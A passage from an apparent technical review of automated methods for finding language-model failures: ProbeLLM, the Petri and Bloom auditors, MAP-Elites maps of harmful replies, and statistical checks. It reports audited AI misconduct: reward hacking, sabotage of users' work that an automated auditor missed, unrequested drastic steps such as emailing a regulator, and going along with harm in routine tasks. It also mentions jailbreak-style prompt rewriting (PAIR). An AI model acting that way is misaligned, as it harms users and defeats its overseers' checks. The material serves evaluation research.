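| Tenancy, arithmetic error | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Tenancy, outdated law | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Tax, arithmetic error | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

When we compare only the questions, the first failure has a cosine similarity of 1 with the second and 0 with the third. When we add the error, both similarities become 0.5, so the two arithmetic errors are only as close as the two tenancy questions. To group the failures by cause, we would have to give the error more weight than the topic. Domino has a setting for this kind of balance, but ProbeLLM's formula doesn't, so the balance depends on the embedding model and on how the two texts are written.

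A clustering method called HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and leaves out failures that don't belong to any. A language model describes each group. Given only failures, it might describe them too broadly, for example by writing that the target misunderstands notice periods even if the target gets most of them right. So ProbeLLM gives it a few failures from the centre of the group and some from the edge, pairing each edge failure with the nearest question that the target answered correctly. If the target fails on a notice served on 31 December but succeeds on one served on 1 March, the description can be narrower, perhaps about months of different lengths. The contrast only suggests a cause, because the nearest success may differ from the failure in several ways and this step doesn't test which of them matters.

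One group of failures that ProbeLLM found concerned database design. In the example, the target had to design a public library database that would avoid inconsistent updates. It correctly created a separate table for authors, but also left an author column in the table of books, so someone correcting an author's name would have to change it in both places. Anyone can confirm this mistake by reading the answer. According to ProbeLLM's description, the target also seems to copy common templates without checking them against the rules, but this is a guess about the cause. A library database can have many acceptable designs, so ProbeLLM's requirement of a verifiable answer still allows questions with more than one correct answer.

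### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, four proprietary (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and eight with open weights. For each model they ran 100 tests from each of five starting benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, language understanding, short Python programs, everyday situations and common misconceptions. Each test cost less than ten cents. Error rates averaged over the five benchmarks ranged from 37% for gpt-oss-20b to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B.

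They compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator. AutoDetect, the tool that Bohacek and colleagues used to check Competency Gaps, groups a model's failures into topics and writes harder questions about each. PAIR rewrites a prompt repeatedly to get past a model's safeguards, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to ordinary questions. The table gives the share of tests that the target failed:

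| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The comparison favors ProbeLLM because its search begins with questions the target model has already failed, while AutoDetect and PAIR begin with a sample of benchmark questions and stop after about three rounds. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference point, since PAIR has a different purpose. ProbeLLM's failures also formed clearer groups. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN left 37% of them ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, about half of ProbeLLM's failures belonged to no group.

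ProbeLLM also produced more groups of failures than the benchmarks did, for example 19 instead of 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 instead of 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered the mix, few groups contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM found failure modes that the benchmarks miss. That is plausible, but style could explain part of the separation, because GPT-5.2 probably phrases its questions differently from the benchmarks. The groups also depend on the clustering settings. If two failures were grouped together under at least one setting, they were grouped together under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target model.

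Several experiments varied parts of the design:

- Searching deeper in the tree raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks.
- Tests built with web search or Python exposed more failures than simple rewording.
- The split between broad and local tests had no clear relationship with the error rate.

None of these experiments removed the tree search or the error descriptions, the two ideas that distinguish the tool. A version that picked its next starting point at random might find almost as many failures, and a version that embedded only the questions might form similar groups. The results are therefore evidence for the tool as a whole, but provide little evidence about whether either idea helps.

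The paper also gives a mathematical argument for local testing. If the target fails at least a share $p$ of the questions near a known failure, then $n$ independent local tests will find another failure with a probability of at least

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails 30% of the questions in an area, ten tests there have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure. But Huang and colleagues treat one further failure as confirmation of a failure mode, which is too lenient. A model that fails a random 10% of all questions, with no weak area, would still fail at least one of ten tests 65% of the time. Evidence of a failure region requires a failure rate there that is clearly higher than the rate elsewhere.

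Two models improved on tests with a high share of failures after training on a mix of failures that ProbeLLM had found and questions they had answered correctly. The gains levelled off at 150 to 200 examples, and the models' scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

### Why these error rates don't describe ordinary use

ProbeLLM searches for failures and tests more heavily wherever it finds them. Llama 3.1 8B failed 90% of the tests ProbeLLM generated from MBPP, but because of this focus on failures, the result doesn't mean the model would fail 90% of programming requests.

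Suppose deadlines make up 5% of what tenants ask about, and the model fails 60% of those questions and 4% of all others. It then fails 6.8% of real requests. A search that has learned to favour deadlines might use 80 of its 100 tests on them and find about 49 failures. That 49% failure rate measures how well the search worked on this model. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the service would need a sample of real requests, or at least a good idea of how common each kind is.

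The failure rate also depends on which model writes the tests. In the runs that started from MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of the tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% of those by GPT-5.2 and 71% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust, since every generator found many failures. But the highest rate came from the oldest generator, which may simply have made more mistakes in its reference answers.

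Comparisons between target models are safer, as long as the generator and starting questions stay the same. Among OpenAI's models, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. A drop that large is hard to attribute to the search alone. A difference of a few points would be much weaker evidence, because each model is tested on a different set of questions.

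### Behaviour with no answer key

Some failures can't be detected by calculation or by checking a reply against a reference answer. For example, a tenant might say that the landlord is listening through the boiler, and the model might agree and suggest ways to collect proof. Someone has to judge whether that reply encouraged a delusion. Developers now use automated auditors to look for this kind of behaviour.

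The best-known auditing tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. It uses three models, an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to try. It then plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the target calls. The target responds as it would to a real user. The auditor can base its next message on the target's last reply, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. The judge then reads the transcript and scores the target for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

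Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with two auditors and three judges, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give the model a chance to misbehave. If 18 of the 181 seeds offered a chance to deceive, a model that deceived every time it could would average about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the number of such seeds would roughly double that average.

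Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version separates the auditor from the target, so users can adjust each independently. Anthropic also added Dish, which runs the target with the software and instructions it would have in real use.

Petri explores many behaviours, while Bloom measures a single one. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

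1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An auditor plays each scenario with the target.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it. The current version of Bloom, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's framework. It can also vary each scenario, for example by adding emotional pressure. Five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests, including the originals.

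### Do the scores measure the behaviour?

To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful. They compared each altered model with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong behaviours, but a tendency that a model picked up by accident in training would probably be fainter and harder to find.

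The researchers also compared judges' scores with human ratings of 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, so agreement with human ratings would need to be checked again for a different judge or behaviour.

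The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which in their study meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. They varied the auditor and the background material it received. Each score for Grok 4.5 below is an average over 20 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 10:

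| Auditor | No extra material | A real codebase | Transcripts from a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target's score could suggest that it almost never cheats or that it nearly always does. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of the increase seen with transcripts of the target's past behaviour. The auditor had apparently learned mainly what kind of task to set, rather than where this target was weak. When the same behaviour was described in different words, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect. Slater and colleagues advise researchers to try several auditors before choosing a set-up.

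Petri's scenarios can also look artificial. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed target models pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick Petri's half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%. When the auditor drafted several versions of each message and revised them using the target's own criticism, the figures rose to 26% and 6%.

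The more realistic audits exposed different failures. In the original versions, Sonnet 4.6 often faced an openly harmful request and refused it. When the same kind of harm was a small part of routine work, the model more often went along with it, often after its reasoning had identified the problem. GPT-5.5 did better in the realistic audits, because many of its worst scores had come from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits seldom created the situations that led to them.

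If the score falls after a test becomes more realistic, the reason is hard to determine. The target may behave better when a situation seems real, or the auditor may have stopped giving it a chance to misbehave. Anthropic found some evidence of the second explanation in Petri 2.0, where certain models missed opportunities that the auditor had made less obvious. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids some of the artificiality by continuing a real coding session.

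Automated auditors can also miss serious problems. In a test with three models that were trying to sabotage their users' work, Anthropic's automated agent caught only one. A person who read some of the transcripts caught the other two.

### Checked answers and graded conversations

When ProbeLLM records that a model got a date wrong, a reader can check the date against a calendar. If the reference answer is right, the failure on that input is real, whichever model wrote the question. Petri's transcripts show what the target model wrote in an invented situation, but whether that counts as deception depends on the definition and the judge. In agent tasks, the consequences are usually simulated too, so if the target deletes a file, the auditor only reports that the file is gone.

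Conversations can reveal behaviour that questions with fixed answers can't, such as giving in to pressure over several turns. They can also support some comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues measured how often four Claude models favoured themselves when acting as neutral judges, while varying the examples, the length of the conversation and the auditor's reasoning effort. The rates changed, but Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest in nearly every set-up. The order of the other three was much less stable, especially when reasoning effort changed. A finding that holds across such changes is more trustworthy than a rate measured in a single set-up.

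Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom is a poor choice for checking whether code works or a calculation is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. But an evaluator can sometimes build a checkable answer into a conversation. For example, a simulated tenant could ask for a deadline, receive the right date and then insist on a wrong one. A program can check whether the model's final date is still correct, so the judge only has to decide whether the reply was too deferential. Slater and colleagues found that the scorer in an existing sycophancy benchmark detected apologies but not whether the model had changed its answer, so they added a second grader to check for that.

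## What does a two-dimensional map of unsafe behaviour show?

ProbeLLM adds topics as it searches, but another kind of search defines the space in advance. The user chooses two or more properties of an input and divides their values into a grid, and a program looks for the worst failure in each cell. The most widely used algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* to find good solutions rather than failures. One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight.

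Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for examples that score highly and differ from one another. *Quality Diversity* (2016) compares it to natural evolution, which improves each species within its own niche.

### A harmless example

Suppose a company wants to know when a model starts to ignore instructions about a document. It chooses two dimensions, the length of the document and the number of instructions, and divides each into three bands. The score is the share of instructions that the model ignores, so a high score is bad. MAP-Elites then works as follows:

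1. The program runs some random tests and puts each one in the cell where it belongs. If two tests belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the test stored there.
3. It runs the new test and works out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a test with a lower score, the program stores the new test there. Otherwise it discards the new test.
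5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Say the program has stored a test with a 2,000-word document and eight instructions, two of which the model ignored. Its score is 0.25. The program rewrites the instructions, the model ignores four of the eight, and the new test replaces the old one with a score of 0.5. Another copy has twelve instructions, so it belongs in the next cell. That cell is empty, so the program keeps the test whatever its score. The finished map might look like this:

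| Document length | 1–5 instructions | 6–10 instructions | 11–15 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 words | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,001–5,000 words | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Over 5,000 words | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |

The model performs fairly well with long documents or with many instructions, but not with both at once. A test of either property by itself could have missed this weakness.

Step 2 gives every filled cell the same chance of being picked, even one with a low score, because a test from one part of the map can lead to a test elsewhere that exposes much worse behaviour. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of their best solutions, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the map. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (*From Admission to Retention*, 2026) tried favouring the cells whose copies seemed most likely to last. On simulated robots, a moderate preference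 did no better than picking at random, and a strong one did worse.

### A map of harmful replies

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to search for harmful replies from language models. One axis of its map is how indirectly a request is worded, and the other is how much authority the user claims. Each axis runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into 25 bands, giving 625 cells. The researchers sent 15,000 queries each to Llama-3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini.

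Two grader models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, such as fraud, hate speech and self-harm. The score for a prompt $p$, which the paper calls Alignment Deviation, is the highest of the ten:

$$Q(p) = \max_{c}\ s_c(p)$$

where $s_c(p)$ is the score in category $c$. A reply that scores 0.9 for fraud and 0 for everything else has a deviation of 0.9, and so does a reply that scores 0.9 in all ten categories.

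A basin, in the paper's definition, is a connected area of the map where the deviation is above 0.5. The published counts, however, are of cells above 0.5 rather than of connected areas:

| Model | Filled cells | Coverage | Cells above 0.5 | Highest score | Average score | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63% | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36% | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
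| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

94% of the filled cells are above the threshold for Llama-3-8B, 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues also report that input filters shrank the failing area on Llama-3-8B but did not remove it.

The difference between Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini is probably real. Two other search methods with the same budget also failed to push GPT-5-Mini above 0.5, while every method Munshi and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B reached 1.0. The finer details of the maps are much harder to interpret.

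A basin may contain several failure modes, because two neighbouring cells can both score 0.9 when one holds a reply about fraud and the other holds hate speech. The word "basin" suggests similar failures because, in physics, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end state, like the slopes around a lake. Munshi and colleagues argue that varied prompts within a basin do lead to similar failures, but the definition doesn't require this.

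### The worst reply, not the usual one

Each cell holds the worst result that the search found there. For Llama-3-8B, 15,000 queries spread over 394 filled cells come to about 38 per cell. Suppose each query in a cell has a 5% chance of producing a reply that scores above 0.5. The chance that at least one of the 38 does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{38} \approx 86\%$$

so the cell would probably look just like one where every query produces a harmful reply. Even with a 1% chance per query, 32% of such cells would end up above the threshold.

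On Llama-3-8B, 15,000 random prompts filled only 33 cells, and 30 of those cells (91%) scored above 0.5. Each cell holds only the worst of about 450 attempts on average, so 91% is not the share of random prompts on which the model fails.

Some of the worst results may also be flukes, since the same prompt could produce a harmful reply once and a refusal the next ten times. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of such luck on a simulated walking robot by running each stored solution 50 more times and rebuilding the map from the averages. The new map lost up to 80% of its filled cells. MAP-Elites is prone to this because a solution that scores well by luck keeps its place until another scores higher.

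A language model's map might lose fewer cells, since its axes describe the prompt, which stays the same when the reply changes. The scores could still fall a lot. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) recommends building the corrected map from the median of 512 repeats. Even 50 repeats for each of Llama-3-8B's 394 stored prompts would take 19,700 queries, more than the original search. Repeats also correct only for random variation between replies. The map would still hold the worst prompt in each cell, which may not resemble the prompts people usually write.

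An earlier tool, *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), mapped failure rates instead. It used MAP-Elites to test a network that read handwritten digits with 99.8% accuracy. Each cell's failure rate was the share of images generated there that the network misread. A cell was marked as a likely failure only if this rate was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. With the usual 95% interval, a cell where every test failed would need at least eight tests to qualify. The maps had several such areas, including one of thin 5s that leaned to the left. The rates separate cells where the network failed once from cells where it failed nearly every time, but they don't describe ordinary handwriting, because the search deliberately made images that were hard to read.

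### Who decides where a prompt goes?

Munshi and colleagues chose the two axes, and different axes would have produced a different map. All the tests were single messages, and the map has no axis for the length of the conversation or the language of the request, so it would not show if a model's safety depended mainly on either.

In DeepHyperion, Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested a simulated self-driving car, and their results show how much the choice of axes matters. When they arranged the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the sharpest turn, no area of the map had a high failure rate. When they used the car's average position in its lane and the variation in its steering, one area clearly did. The second result is partly circular, though, because failure meant leaving the lane, and a car that drives near the edge is already close to doing that.

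More axes would help, but each one multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with 25 bands would give 15,625 cells, more than the 15,000 queries used on each model. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) describes this growth as a handicap for searches that depend on a grid.

*Manifold of Failure* used GPT-5-Mini, one of the three models under test, to place each prompt on the axes. Zohdinasab and colleagues checked their axes against human ratings of 630 images of digits. The ratings covered properties such as boldness, and the researchers looked for a computer measurement that matched them. They dropped smoothness because the raters often disagreed about it and the best measurement had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ratings. Judging how indirect a request is seems at least as hard as judging how smooth a digit is.

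Language models also favour certain numbers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100, they gave 90 and 95 far too often and preferred round numbers in general. Newer models still do this. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gave graders scales with unusual limits, and on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the grades were exactly 7.0.

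Both studies are about quality grades, but the same habit would distort a map. Each band on the axes is 0.04 wide, so a scorer that used only one decimal place could reach 11 of the 25 bands on each axis, or 121 of the 625 cells. One that used multiples of 0.05 could reach 21 bands, or 441 cells. The fullest map has 452 filled cells, so GPT-5-Mini must have used some other values too, but it may have used them rarely.

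All three maps have narrow horizontal bands where the deviation changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues consider these bands important and infer that models have thresholds for recognising authority. Rounding could also produce the bands, because some rows would receive few prompts, and the worst of a few results tends to be less bad than the worst of many.

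Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models with 3,000 queries each. For any two of these models, between 48% and 69% of the cells filled in at least one map were filled in both. If each map had filled a random quarter of the grid, the overlap would be about 14%. The researchers conclude that some failures are universal across model families. That may be right, but a scorer that favours the same cells every time would increase the overlap even if the models shared no weakness.

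The share of cells above the threshold also depends on how the grid is drawn. Suppose a quarter of the cells are above it, scattered at random, and the map is redrawn with cells twice as wide and twice as tall. Each new cell keeps the worst result from the four old cells it covers, so about 68% of the new cells will be above the threshold, although the model hasn't changed. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures of quality and diversity that need no grid, partly to avoid this sort of dependence.

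### Empty cells

An empty cell is not evidence that the model is safe there. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may stay empty because nothing can belong in it, as when no robot could physically have that combination of height and weight, or because the search failed to find anything that does.

*Manifold of Failure* contains good evidence that the second reason applies. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled 227 cells, while a rival search method with the same budget filled 395. So at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty were reachable. The paper describes one part of this map as "largely unexplored or safe", which treats two different findings as one. It also classifies GPT-5-Mini's whole map as safe, though 173 of its cells are empty.

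Only 73 of the 395 cells the rival search filled (18%) were above 0.5, compared with 64% for MAP-Elites. Munshi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that MAP-Elites is better at finding failures. It also means that both percentages depend on the search method as well as the model.

### Why does GPT-5-Mini stop at exactly 0.50?

Munshi and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.50 to stronger alignment. But a limit set by the model's own behaviour could have been 0.43 or 0.58, and it would be a coincidence for it to fall exactly on the threshold. All three search methods tried on GPT-5-Mini peaked at 0.50, and so did one of the methods tried on GPT-OSS-20B, although that model reached 1.00 under three others.

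The way the paper combines its graders suggests another explanation. Each grader gives a vote, safe or unsafe, and a confidence score. The paper's settings give equal weight to the votes and the average probability, which suggests a formula like

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{share of unsafe votes} + 0.5 \times \text{average probability}$$

If neither grader votes "unsafe", the first term is zero and the score can't exceed 0.5. The ceiling would then come from the formula.

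GPT-5-Mini's average of 0.47 is still odd, because graders who had voted "safe" would have had to put the probability of harm at about 94% on average. The graders may sometimes have given their confidence in their own vote instead of the probability of harm. A reply that a grader was 95% sure was safe would then score 0.475. GPT-OSS-20B has some cells close to 0, which counts against this explanation unless the graders were inconsistent.

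If the formula does cause the ceiling, the absence of cells above 0.5 is still good news, perhaps better than the paper reports, because it would mean that the graders never agreed that a reply in the map was unsafe. But a score of 0.47 would then not mean moderate harm, or half the harm of Llama-3-8B's 0.93. Publishing the votes and the probabilities separately would show whether the formula causes the ceiling.

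### The summed score

The last column of the results gives the QD-score, the standard measure in quality-diversity research, which is the sum of the scores of all the filled cells. It equals the number of filled cells multiplied by their average score, so GPT-5-Mini gets about 212 (452 × 0.47) and GPT-OSS-20B about 166 (227 × 0.73).

GPT-5-Mini therefore ranks as worse than GPT-OSS-20B by summed score, 213.2 to 165.8, even though it has no cells above the threshold and GPT-OSS-20B has 146. These figures, from Munshi and colleagues' own results, contradict their statement that GPT-5-Mini has the lowest summed score of the three models. Its score is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's only because the search filled twice as many of its cells. A more thorough search of a safe model would raise its score further.

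Adding up the scores of all the cells loses detail that the map was meant to show. For example, a hundred cells at 0.4 and forty cells at 1.0 both add up to 40. Flageat and colleagues recommend a curve called the archive profile, which gives the number of cells that score at or above each possible value. The published results are enough to plot two points on each model's curve. GPT-5-Mini has the most filled cells (452), followed by Llama-3-8B (394) and GPT-OSS-20B (227). Llama-3-8B has the most cells above 0.5 (370), followed by GPT-OSS-20B (146), while GPT-5-Mini has none. The summed score is proportional to the area under the whole curve, so it combines how many cells are filled with how high they score.

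Munshi and colleagues nevertheless use the summed score to rank their five additional models. Mistral Large 3 comes first with 139.4 and Llama 4 Maverick second with 122.4. Their standard deviations over three runs were 73.2 and 80.2, so another set of runs could easily reverse the order. The scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied much less, by 3.4 and 1.7.

### A surface or a coloured grid?

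Munshi and colleagues refer to a manifold in their paper's title and conclude that failures form "continuous, structured landscapes". In the slice discovery work by Yu and colleagues, a manifold was a curved shape that they approximated by linking similar items. Munshi and colleagues' evidence is a grid of scores, and contour maps and three-dimensional plots drawn from it.

Those plots can't establish continuity, because they fill in values between the cells. Munshi and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each point from the points around it. Their version assumes a smooth surface, so it would produce one even from scattered scores.

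Two of the three maps are also too uniform to test the idea. Nearly every filled cell is high for Llama-3-8B and close to 0.5 for GPT-5-Mini. Shuffling Llama-3-8B's scores among its filled cells would still leave two neighbours on the same side of the threshold 89% of the time. The same shuffle would give 54% for GPT-OSS-20B, the only model whose map varies enough for a real test. Its high cells cluster in parts of the map, which suggests some structure. But Munshi and colleagues also describe this map as rough, with small changes to a prompt flipping the model between high and low scores, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth surface.

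A cluster of high scores could also be variants of a single successful prompt, because MAP-Elites fills new cells with changed copies of old tests. Mouret and Clune found that most of the solutions in their map descended from ones nearby. To rule out this explanation, researchers could run the search several times from unrelated starting prompts. They could then hide some of the cells in one run and check whether the neighbouring cells in another run predict the hidden scores better than a shuffled map does.

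## How can a real failure region be told from a false one?

A cluster of wrong answers, a weak branch of a skill tree or a group of high-scoring cells on a map is only a suspected failure region. The failures may be due to chance, the region's description may not fit the items in it, or the grader may have been wrong. The pattern may also depend on one embedding or one way of wording the questions. Each possibility needs its own check.

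### Chance

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of question, and an evaluator tests it on 20 slices of 30 questions each. Any one slice has about a 7% chance of scoring 80% or less. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1-(1-0.073)^{20} \approx 78\%$$

An evaluator who reports every slice at 80% or below will usually report a weakness that doesn't exist. Automatic searches can make this worse because they may compare thousands of possible slices.

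A confidence interval shows how little 30 questions can establish. For answers graded right or wrong on a small test, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of right answers, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 24 right answers out of 30, it runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, so the true accuracy could still be 90%.

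The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable on small slices. If a model gets 30 out of 30 items right, the formula gives 100% plus or minus 0, as if the model could never fail there. The Wilson interval gives 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language it couldn't identify (17%), compared with 4 of 46 harmless items in English (9%). The interval for the first group's error rate runs from 5% to 45%. If the system had got one more of the 12 right, its error rate for that group would have been slightly lower than for English.

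An interval for one slice doesn't account for the other 19 the evaluator checked. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of slices. The evaluator then flags a slice only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that bad if the slice is no weaker than the rest) is below 0.25%, which for 30 questions means 21 or fewer correct answers. The chance of any false alarm among the 20 slices falls from 78% to about 4%. But the evaluator will also miss real weaknesses, since a slice with a true accuracy of 75% would score that low only about a third of the time.

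The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported, instead of the chance of having any. The evaluator sorts the p-values of all $L$ slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and reports the first $r$ slices. With $q$ at 10% and 20 slices, the limit is 0.5% for the first slice, 1% for the second and so on. Suppose the two worst slices score 21 and 22 out of 30, which gives p-values of 0.2% and 0.8%, and no other slice scores below 24. This method reports both slices, while Bonferroni's at the same 10% level reports only the first.

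Retesting on new questions is a more direct check. If every slice that scored 80% or less is retested on 30 new questions, the chance that any healthy slice scores that low both times is about 10%. With 150 new questions, a healthy slice has about a 0.02% chance of scoring 80% or less. An evaluator who can't get new questions can set aside some of the existing ones at the start. *SubROC* (2025), a tool for finding weak subgroups, searches one part of the data and tests the subgroups it finds on the other.

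Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a pattern can shrink under these checks. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. In one analysis, they compared its error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties. In the half of the data used for the search, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions with many named entities. The p-value for this gap was 0.8% before correction for all 34 properties and 28% after. In the other half, the gap was only 5 points.

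A search tool called SliceLine also found groups in the LongBench results with error rates of 85% to 93%, which could easily be mistaken for serious weaknesses. But none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues tested on this benchmark passed all their checks.

A failure region that the procedure doesn't confirm on a small test may well be real. In simulations with similar sample sizes, the procedure confirmed a true gap of 15 points only 4% to 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points, or 46 in the LongBench set-up, for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.

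Repantis and colleagues' own procedure compares each property with randomly shuffled copies of the properties. In simulations with no real pattern, it still reported a pattern in 3% to 9% of audits. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same check on held-out data, did so in less than 2%, so this older method seems the better default.

### Wrong description

A group of failures can be real even if its description is wrong. In a study with 15 computer science students who had some background in machine learning, Johnson and colleagues tested how often this happens. They used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors in it. The slice discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 slices. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

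Each student looked at 20 photographs from each of 12 slices and wrote down where the model seemed to do badly. The students produced 180 hypotheses, such as that the model misses broccoli on pizza. To check a hypothesis, the researchers gathered up to 40 photographs that matched it, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general.

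The researchers found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses, and 51% of those were correct. The share of correct hypotheses was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the 20-point margin, but this was a small study of one model and five kinds of object.

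Slice discovery methods aim for coherent groups, but coherence did not indicate whether a hypothesis was correct. Hypotheses whose description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. Three students looked at each slice, and they all described the same group for only 25% of the slices. For 30%, all three gave different answers.

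A coherent slice can mislead because the search selects for errors. Suppose the tenants' advice service has 100 questions about subletting, and the model gets 90 right, the same share as on every other topic. A method that rewards error might return a group of ten subletting questions, eight of which the model got wrong. The model fails on 10% of subletting questions, but a reader would conclude from this group that it fails on 80%, because everything in the group is clearly about subletting. The group's error rate is higher because the search left out most of the questions the model got right.

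The way to check a suspected failure region is to collect every item that fits its description and measure accuracy on all of them. A keyword search rarely finds them all. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the hotel reviews about location. A longer list of phrases, which they wrote after reading 30% of the relevant reviews, still found only 65%.

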